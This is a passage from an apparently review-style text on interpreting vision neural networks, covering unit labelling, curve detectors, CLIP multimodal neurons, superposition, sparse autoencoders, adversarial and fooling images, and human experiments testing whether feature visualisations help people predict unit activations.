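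That threshold is low. Suppose a unit's marked areas add up to 10,000 pixels, the cats in the collection also cover 10,000, and the two overlap in 800. Together they cover 19,200 pixels, so the score is about 0.042. The unit counts as a cat detector, although 92% of its marked area lies outside any cat. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The score is therefore more reliable for comparing networks than for identifying what a single unit detects.

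They also compared the labels with people's judgement, using AlexNet, an earlier classifier, which they had trained to recognise places. Raters looked at 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted existing human descriptions for 194 of the 256 units. For those 194 units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, and a second group accepted 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there largely because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

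A missing word can also lead to a wrong label. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* describes a unit whose best match under a similar labelling was "cat", although it seems to detect whiskers pointing left.

Network Dissection also made it possible to test whether single units are the right thing to examine. If one unit detects dogs and another detects cars, we can replace them with their sum and their difference. The next layer could undo this mixing, so no information is lost, but neither new unit has as clear a meaning. The sum, for example, is active for both dogs and cars. When Bau and colleagues mixed all 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with a random rotation, the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

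An earlier study had found random mixtures just as meaningful as single units. *Feature Visualization* reports, from experience, something in between. Random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. The methods may explain part of the difference. A person can usually find something in common among a handful of top images, while Network Dissection counts only overlap across a whole collection.

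### Curve detectors

Many researchers doubted that any single unit represents something meaningful. An apparent curve detector, for example, might instead respond to something that often appears alongside curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined this possibility in ten units in layer 3b of GoogLeNet. They chose curves partly because curves are easy to draw and the layer is close to the input.

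Generated pictures of these units always showed curves, even with a diversity term. But many of the photographs that most activated one unit, number 379, were of clocks, which at first suggested that it responded to something else. To find out which part of a photograph was responsible, the researchers multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight. Each product is that activation's share of the unit's own activation, which is the sum of these products before the network replaces negative values with zero. Pictures built from the shares showed that the unit was responding to curves in the photographs.

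Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images into four groups by hand, without seeing how strongly each activated the unit. The groups were curves at the right angle, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle and images with no curve. Images that strongly activated the unit were reliably curves. But the unit was active in only 11% of cases, usually very weakly, and most of the images classed as curves activated it little or not at all.

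Whether this counts against the curve hypothesis depends on how much weak activations matter. The researchers weighted each activation by its size, so a unit that outputs 1 for a hundred photographs and 50 for two others gets half its total from those two. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of unit 379's total. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noise, and pointed to faint curves in many images that Cammarata had placed in other groups. They are probably right about many of these, but they used pictures made by feature visualisation to find the faint curves, so this isn't a fully independent check.

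Drawn curves gave clearer results. Some raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The unit responded more to smooth arcs than to angles, and colour made little difference. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the activation of one curve unit fell as the activation of the next unit in the family rose. But tiny changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the detectors are fragile.

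The weights provided another kind of evidence. Olah and colleagues describe positive weights from simpler curve units arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from units for the opposite orientation. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team set the weights of a small network by hand in this pattern, and its units behaved much like the original units over a range of angles and radii.

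These checks fail in different ways, so their agreement is strong evidence that curves activate these units. They don't rule out that a second, rare kind of input also activates them. The checks took months for ten units, though the team had expected them to take a week.

### CLIP units for people and ideas

Curves all look roughly alike, but Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units in CLIP that respond to one subject in very different forms. The first, which they noticed in dataset examples, responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of the character, and to pictures of the written word "spider". The unit is in the image half of CLIP, so it receives the word as pixels, not tokens. By contrast, a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to photographs of faces hardly responds to drawings of them.

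Goh and colleagues studied a unit that responds to Donald Trump by hand-sorting about 650 images chosen from across its range of activations. At activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to him. At lower activations, the unit also responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. The top photographs alone would have suggested that the unit responded only to Trump.

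OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, describes a unit that responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". This suggested that the characters alone might change the model's answer, and when the researchers added them to a picture of a dog, CLIP classified the picture as a piggy bank. Inspection also exposed potentially harmful associations, such as a link between a unit for the Middle East and terrorism.

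CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers could not find a unit for the city. They concluded that the information must be spread across many units. Searching unit by unit can therefore miss something the network has learned.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Unit 55 in layer 4e of GoogLeNet is the standard example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated things. When *Feature Visualization* used the diversity term on it, some pictures showed cats and foxes and others showed cars. The pictures contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, with no sign of anything in between, which suggests that the unit isn't responding to a subtle property that cat faces and cars share.

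Olah and colleagues found a clue to how such units arise. Layer 4c has a unit that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The weights to the next layer spread the car signal over several units that mostly respond to dogs, although that layer could have kept a separate car unit. The researchers call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has units.

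A layer with four units shows how this could work. If each feature activates two of the four, there are six possible pairs, so the layer can store six features:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cup | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bird | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each unit now responds to three unrelated things. Unit 1, for example, is active for dogs, cups and trees. If only one feature is present, such as a dog, the next layer can still recognise it from the pair of active units. But a dog and a car together activate all four units, as do a cup and a bird, so the next layer can't distinguish the two combinations. The scheme therefore works best for things that rarely appear in the same picture.

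Real networks have far more room for this. A layer with $n$ units can have only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

### Looking for features across many units

If features are spread over many units, researchers need a way to find the directions. Sparse autoencoders are now the main tool. In a common version, the added network turns a layer's activations $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $z$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$. Training minimises

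$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on active features. In the four-unit layer, a dog gives the activations $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. The autoencoder could rebuild these with one feature for unit 1 and another for unit 2, each with strength 1, for a total of 2. It could also use a single "dog" feature that points halfway between the two units. If every feature direction has length 1, the dog feature needs a strength of only 1.41. Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, so the penalty favours the dog feature.

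Training uses no labels, so researchers still have to find out what each feature means. As with units, they look at the photographs that activate the feature most, or make a picture by maximising $z_i$.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to GoogLeNet's early layers and found that some units nobody had been able to interpret help represent features people can recognise. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the later layers 4a to 4e. Each layer has parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and the study found examples in every layer of similar features gathering in the same branch.

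In *SALVE*, Vegard Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on a small version of ResNet that classifies a few kinds of object. Maximising one feature turned noise first into circles and then into objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Heatmaps over a photograph showed other features active on the ball's surface and on parts of the club. Flovik then weakened the feature for "church" by shrinking the final-layer weights through which it acts. The network almost completely stopped recognising churches but did about as well as before on the other classes.

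One feature was most active for towers, and its top photographs included both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. When Flovik weakened this feature, accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches, probably because the network could also recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass and steeples. The photographs correctly showed what activated the feature, but they did not show that only one of the two classes depended on it.

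### How typical the examined units are

Curve detectors are a favourable case, chosen because they are easy to study. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* avoids this selection bias by including every unit in the layers it covers, but many units received only a few minutes' attention. It calls its groups of similar units ad hoc and some of them low-confidence.

Goh and colleagues examined 50 units from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image half and judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, and 6% made no sense to them. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in the researchers' judgements. They relied on generated pictures and the inputs that activated each unit most, so they could have missed second meanings at moderate activations.

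In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. For each of 559 photographs of varied subjects, they selected the three features that contributed most to a model's classification. Participants studied a MACO picture of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it and heatmaps of where it was active. They then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to appear or described the feature in words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

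On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained with class labels and between 71 and 80 for the four general-purpose models, which included CLIP and DINOv3. People's descriptions of the general-purpose models' features also agreed less. Catalogues of older classifiers may therefore make newer models seem easier to interpret than they are.

People evidently didn't notice when they were doing worse. On average they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicks and the least agreement between descriptions, though average confidence only ranged from 3.4 to 3.7 out of 5.

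The best predictor of success was the degree to which a model's features were confined to small regions of the image, which had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the score for clicks across the six models. A wheel or an eye is easier to point to than a property of a whole scene, so whole-scene features are probably under-represented among those that researchers have named.

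## Meaningless images that classifiers label with confidence

Every feature in the catalogues has a name because researchers looked for things that people recognise. But classifiers also respond strongly to patterns that people find meaningless.

### Small changes that add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a classifier labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. They called the altered images adversarial examples. They made AlexNet label a random selection of altered photographs as ostriches. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

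Random noise does far less harm than changes chosen by the search. In a test on handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified about half of them correctly. The changes chosen by the search were a sixteenth of that size but caused errors on every digit.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the difference with arithmetic. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 by 100 image, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. If we raise each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lower each of the others by 0.01, every pixel adds 0.001 to the activation, and the total rises by 10. If we choose the signs at random instead, the contributions mostly cancel and the activation typically moves by about 0.1. The total effect of matching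 the signs to the weights grows with the number of pixels, so in a 10 by 10 image it would be only 0.1.

For a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Here $J$ is the error that training tries to reduce, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change to each pixel. One such step with $\epsilon = 0.25$, which leaves digits easy to read, made a network misclassify 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The arithmetic only partly explains this effect in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that real networks behave less like a weighted sum in the direction of this step than in a random direction.

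Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the method on a classifier that really is a weighted sum, trained to tell 3s from 7s. The method raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The pattern they added was the sign of each weight, so it accurately shows which way to change each pixel to move the score. Even so, people can't see anything in it related to 3s or 7s.

### Fooling images

An adversarial example still contains a real photograph, but in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made images without one, using an evolutionary algorithm. For each class, the algorithm keeps the image that has scored the highest confidence for that class so far. At each step it copies one of these images, changes the copy at random and checks the network's confidence in every class. The copy replaces the stored image for any class in which it scores higher.

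The researchers stored the images in two ways. In the first, every pixel changed independently, which produced images like television static. In the second, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced abstract patterns with symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a website had already used the second method to breed recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked, which showed that it could draw objects. The researchers had hoped to get recognisable images too.

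For a network trained on digits, both methods reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, and the images looked nothing like handwriting. For AlexNet, which has 1,000 classes, the static reached a median confidence of only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although confidence exceeded 99% for 45 classes. The patterns reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about as high as real photographs. Gradient ascent on the class probability produced a third kind of image, also mostly unrecognisable, with 99.99% confidence.

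Many of the patterns contained a feature of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. A person who knows the label can often see the reason for it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give, and they did well above chance on most of the images. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements, confidence often fell slightly. The extra copies had raised the score, which suggests that AlexNet relied on parts of objects more than on their overall arrangement.

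The researchers tried to fix this by adding the fooling images to the training set as a separate class. After 15 rounds of this on digits, evolution still found new images that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence. With AlexNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence for patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. But because the retrained network had learned to detect the drawing method rather than the absence of an object, it also put 45 of 70 pictures from the website in the fooling class, although people could recognise them.

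Newer classifiers have the same weakness. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiments on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It also tested a much simpler search, which starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time and keeps the change if confidence rises. The table gives the median confidence over all 1,000 classes.

| Network | Evolved patterns | Evolved static | SPOOF | SPOOF after retraining |
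|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91% | 26% | 97% | 97% |
| ResNet-50 | 52% | 29% | 98% | 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79% | 95% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

The SPOOF images were almost entirely black, with fewer than 4% of their pixels changed. After retraining, the search had three times as many attempts, so retraining slowed the process of fooling the classifier but didn't prevent it.

Current models can still be good at recognising damaged images. In *LAION-C* (2025), the best vision models matched or beat people on heavily distorted pictures, whereas people had been far ahead a few years earlier. Those distortions did not come from a search for a particular network's mistakes.

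### Faults far from the training data

One interpretation of these results is that the network is wrong about inputs unlike anything in its training. Ordinary training makes a classifier separate the classes, but doesn't establish where a class ends on the side away from the others. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the region of possible images a network labels "lion" can therefore be much larger than the region that lions occupy. An image deep inside the larger region can get a high score without resembling a lion.

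Goodfellow and colleagues showed that such images are easy to find by giving a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise. For 98% of them, it assigned some digit a probability above one half. Softmax was partly responsible, since the figure fell to 68% when they gave each digit an independent probability instead. A network whose units respond only near particular points made no such errors, but networks of that type generalise poorly. The researchers concluded that the elaborate structure of the evolved patterns came from the search method and wasn't needed to fool a network. This is the problem of priors again, since the striking features of an image may come from the program that drew it.

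In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) starts with a correctly classified photograph and changes it by at least a set amount while keeping the network's label. The objects turn into coloured noise, but the network's confidence stays near 100%. With small colour photographs, a second network still labelled 49% of the most altered images correctly. With larger ImageNet photographs, the share was about 10%, and it fell to zero as the changes grew. By then, whatever preserved the label worked only on the original network, as we would expect of a fault. The human test had only five participants, so most of the evidence that the objects had become unrecognisable comes from other networks.

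### Features that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the class, and that networks learn them because training rewards anything predictive. On this view, an adversarial example changes a real feature that people do not perceive.

The definitions are for two classes, with the label $y$ equal to 1 or −1. A feature $f$ is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each image. Suppose the average is 0.5. If small changes to the pixels can shift the feature by at most 0.1, the average can only fall to 0.4, and the feature is robust. If they can shift it by 0.8, the average can fall to −0.3, and the feature is non-robust, although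 it still helps predict the class in ordinary photographs.

To test the idea, the researchers took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each image slightly until a standard network gave it a different label. They stored the image under that new label, so a person would see, for example, a dog marked "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

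| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine groups of ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with each class relabelled as one other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance on CIFAR-10 is 10%. The last row is the most impressive because the visible content in those training images is misleading. If every dog in training is labelled "frog", a network that relies on what people can see will classify real dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The network in the last row scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds in ordinary photographs.

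Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the version with random labels. Pushing a picture of a dog towards "cat" can make it slightly more cat-like in ways that people could see if the change were larger, and random labels don't contradict that signal. When trained on this set, a simple classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs. When trained on the set with systematic relabelling, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance, so the weakness doesn't affect the stronger result.

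### Both kinds exist

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran's method alters an image to push one network towards a wrong label while keeping ten similar networks on the right one. The resulting images fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelling experiment with these images, the network trained on them classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on ordinary adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature.

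Researchers have since asked how common each kind is. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and measured how much a perturbation changed their combined output. A large change suggests that the perturbation altered something all the copies had learned from the data. Very weak perturbations often exploited faults in a single network, while stronger ones mostly altered shared features.

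They also flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the images at random, as they had done in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, but 86% of those designed to fool only one network returned to the correct label. The random shifts used in feature visualisation therefore probably remove many faults specific to one network and leave more of the features that networks share. A smoothness penalty also weakens fine shared features.

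Other recent work qualifies this account but doesn't refute it. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead standard networks even on unaltered photographs, and recounts a 2023 argument that these features help only when a network learns from labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples come from superposition instead, which is plausible because a network can confuse features that share units.

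A meaningless image may reflect a fault in one network or a real regularity in the data, and we can't tell which by looking at it. It helps to check whether the image affects other networks, whether the effect survives small random changes to the image, and whether a new network can learn anything useful from such images.

### Why an accurate picture can look like noise

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a case that can be solved exactly, which we can reduce to two pixels. Measured from mid-grey, the pixels average 1 and 0.1 in one class, and −1 and −0.1 in the other. The first pixel has a variance of 1 and the second 0.01, so both are equally informative because each average lies one standard deviation from zero.

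The best classifier weights each pixel by its average divided by its variance, which gives the first pixel a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 10. Gradient ascent therefore changes the second pixel ten times as fast as the first, even though the difference between the classes is only a tenth as large there. The resulting image resembles neither class, but it correctly shows what the classifier is sensitive to.

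Adversarial training changes this. At every step, it looks for the small perturbation that does most damage and trains the network on the perturbed image. In the analysis by Ilyas and colleagues, this has the effect of replacing each variance $s$ with a larger one:

$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}}$$

A smaller $\lambda$ corresponds to stronger perturbations. At $\lambda = 4$, the variances become about 1.46 and 0.31, and the weights 0.69 and 0.33. The search now mostly changes the first pixel, where people can see the difference between the classes.

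### Pictures from adversarially trained classifiers

Real networks behave much as this example suggests. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) optimised images, without a regulariser, to maximise the activation of single units in the last layer before the class scores. With a standard ResNet-50, the images stayed close to their starting point or filled with patterns that were hard to make out. With an adversarially trained one, recognisable features appeared, and the same unit gave the same feature from different starting images. That feature also appeared in photographs that strongly activated the unit. In standard classifiers, even regularised images for this layer tend to be unreadable collages.

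Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated images by raising a class's score in one adversarially trained network. Their images had an Inception Score of 259, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. This score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently. On FID, their images did much worse than BigGAN's, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to make other classifiers confident too. The Inception Score may therefore overstate the images' quality.

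Later work has used these clearer gradients. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) improved a diffusion model's images by steering it with an adversarially trained classifier. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) found that maps of the pixels that influenced such a classifier followed the anatomy in medical scans more closely than maps from a standard classifier.

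Engstrom and colleagues regard the absence of a regulariser as a major advantage, because nothing in the search can add content to the image. They are right, but the assumptions about what people can see are now in the training instead, and that training produces a different network. Santurkar and colleagues used one for ImageNet that was only 45% accurate. Its pictures don't show what a standard classifier has learned, and Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of a standard classifier can be both faithful and fully meaningful to people while the classifier relies on non-robust features.

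A network with recognisable visualisations can still accept unrecognisable images. Borji also tested an adversarially trained network, and it kept its original labels just as reliably while the photographs gradually turned into noise.

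## Whether the pictures help people predict a network

A picture can be easy to recognise but give little information about what a unit will do. If it shows what the unit detects, people who have studied the picture should be better at predicting which new images will activate the unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on interpreting AI systems, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the share of predictions people get right with it minus the share they get right without it.

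The benefit of the pictures is the difference between how often people answer correctly with them and without them. Suppose people choose between two answers and get 70% right with the pictures. If they would get 60% right without them, perhaps because one answer looks more likely anyway, the pictures add 10 percentage points. Comparing the 70% with the 50% expected from guessing would overstate the benefit as 20 points.

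### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to measure how well people can predict the activations of units inside a network. It used GoogLeNet and the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization*.

Each trial used one channel. The participant saw two photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low activation, and had to pick the one that strongly activated the channel. Nine reference images that strongly activate the channel appeared on one side of the photographs, and nine that give it very low activations appeared on the other. The participant then found out whether the choice was right. The reference images were generated pictures in some trials and real photographs in others, and a third group of trials had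 none.

Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took the first test, which covered 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with generated pictures and 92% with photographs. Without reference images they were close to chance, so the generated pictures raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points and the photographs by roughly 40. When people answered correctly, they were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that the photographs helped more.

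A second experiment had 23 participants, 10 of them experts, and varied the number and kind of reference images. Experts and lay people did about equally well. Participants scored higher with photographs than with generated pictures in all four layouts. The scores were 91% and 72% with the original layout, and 73% and 65% with only one strongly activating image.

Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were chosen because their pictures looked especially clear. People did slightly better on these than on the randomly chosen channels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is some reassurance that the hand-picked examples in publications don't exaggerate how much the pictures help, although a test with ten people could easily miss a modest difference. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the generated pictures were, and their average rating was near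 neutral.

The task arguably favours photographs, because the images in the middle are also photographs and come from the same extremes of activation as those at the sides. A participant who sees nine dogs at the side and one dog in the middle can choose correctly without knowing whether the channel responds to ears, fur or whole dogs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how networks behave on natural images, so a test should measure that. This is a good defence of the task. But supporters of generated pictures make a more specific claim that the task can't test, which is that the pictures separate the cause of an activation from whatever usually accompanies it.

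### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test whether the pictures help people predict how a network responds to a change in an image. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. If the channel detects dogs' heads, the answer is the copy in which the head is still visible. Recognising that the photograph shows a dog doesn't help, because both copies show the same dog.

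The experiment ran online with 323 people and more than 12,000 trials. Each person saw only one kind of reference image, and the analysis used 50 people per condition who had passed attention checks. People were right 60% of the time without reference images and 67% of the time with nine generated pictures. They were right between 66% and 67% of the time with photographs, with a mixture of five photographs and four generated pictures, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important region.

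By the survey's definition, the generated pictures helped by about 7 points, and photographs helped by about the same amount. Combining the two brought no extra benefit in this task, which matters because researchers who catalogue units usually look at both kinds of image.

People could also have earned some of the score without knowing anything about the channel. Always choosing the copy whose square covered less of the main object would have been right 63% of the time, and so would always choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer region, such as blue sky.

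The low scores weren't due to careless participants. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. The team also repeated the earlier task online with 260 people, who scored 84% with photographs and 65% with generated pictures, so online testing could detect a difference.

People often disagreed about the answers. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

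$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of trials on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The average values were no higher than 0.40. With two equally likely answers, a value of 0.40 means that two people agree on about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. People who had seen generated pictures agreed with one another relatively little, perhaps because such pictures are less familiar than photographs.

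But the test was coarse, because each square covered about 16% of the image, often enough to hide a whole head. A picture that correctly shows that a channel responds to eyes gives no advantage when the same square hides the eyes and the rest of the face. The experiment also covered only 18 channels of one network. People found it easy to predict a channel that apparently detected yellow and black together, but their predictions for many others stayed close to chance whatever references they were given. These results are evidence against a large general advantage for generated pictures, but a few pictures may still isolate a cause that photographs leave unclear.

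### Larger and newer networks

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and there were reasons to hope that later networks would be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so it might not need to store several features in one. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, so they might use features people recognise.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this by running the two-photograph task on nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Two were vision transformers, and one was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 responses passed every quality check.

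With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network. They did no better with any of the newer networks than with GoogLeNet, and slightly worse with ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. Most differences between networks weren't statistically significant. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided that a difference of 10 points would matter in practice, and they concluded that none of the differences they found did.

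Photographs were also more helpful than generated pictures for every network on which the researchers tried both. Generated pictures were significantly more useful for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one, as we would expect from the clearer pictures that Engstrom and colleagues obtained from such networks. But even for the adversarially trained network, photographs were far more helpful.

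A weak search can't explain why people learned less from these pictures. The researchers adjusted the diversity term separately for each unit, making the pictures as varied as possible while they still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset.

The experiment did not test generated pictures for vision transformers because the usual method produced incoherent images for them and the researchers didn't trust the one published alternative. Fel and colleagues published another method, MACO, the same year, partly to address this problem.

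### Less extreme photographs

All the scores so far come from photographs at the far ends of a unit's range, which is the easiest case. Borowski and colleagues had warned that people might do worse with more ordinary photographs. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with a standard ResNet-50 and one trained like CLIP. They kept the same reference images but drew the photographs in the middle from less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more than 99% of others do.

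This small change brought people's scores with generated pictures close to chance. Scores with photographs also dropped sharply and fell further at the 95th percentile. People's scores on a unit in the easy version only weakly predicted how much their scores would fall.

The harder task would be unfair if a unit responded most strongly to one thing and slightly less strongly to another, because the references would then show the wrong thing. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single smooth one. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the activations for two kinds of image can overlap and form one smooth peak.

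People also had trouble telling when generated pictures had misled them. Their confident answers were correct more often than their less confident ones for almost every network when they saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw generated pictures.

### Scores without participants

Experiments like these are too expensive to run on whole networks. The researchers estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units they counted in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already discussed running trials on a computer instead of with people. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel fully automated the two-photograph task.

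Their program uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which its developers had adjusted to match people's judgements. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating photographs in the middle, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the two sets of references. The program computes the average similarity $s$ between each photograph and each set, and converts the results into a probability of choosing correctly:

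$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)) - (s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-))\,\big]\Big)$$

The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability rises. Suppose the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.60 to the first set and 0.30 to the second, and the other photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The differences are 0.30 and −0.10, so the bracket is 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40. If $\alpha$ is 5, the probability is $\sigma(2)$, or about 0.88. The average over 20 such trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

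The researchers used photographs as references and compared this score with the human results from 2023. The correlation was 0.80 for single units and 0.98 for network averages. The human scores for single units are noisy, so even a perfect measure would be expected to reach only about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to pick 42 units it rated easiest and 42 it rated hardest in each of two networks, and tested them on 236 new participants. The participants found the first group easier than randomly chosen units and the second group harder.

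DreamSim compares whole images, without any information about which part of a photograph activated the unit. Since it still predicts people's scores so well, people may also be solving many trials by judging overall resemblance.

Zimmermann and colleagues later scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between networks came from how many units scored close to chance, while the best units scored similarly in every network.

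The researchers also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined while accuracy kept rising. They suggest that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, and later replaces them with more complicated ones that people find harder to understand. Before training, when its weights were random, the network already scored above chance, apparently because many units depended on colour. A high score therefore means that a unit's top images look alike, but the unit may not have learned anything useful.

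Research on language models has a similar problem. A common approach is to have one model write an explanation of a neuron, use the explanation to simulate the neuron's activations, and compare these with the real ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that scores for automated explanations can be too similar to distinguish a trained model from one with random weights.

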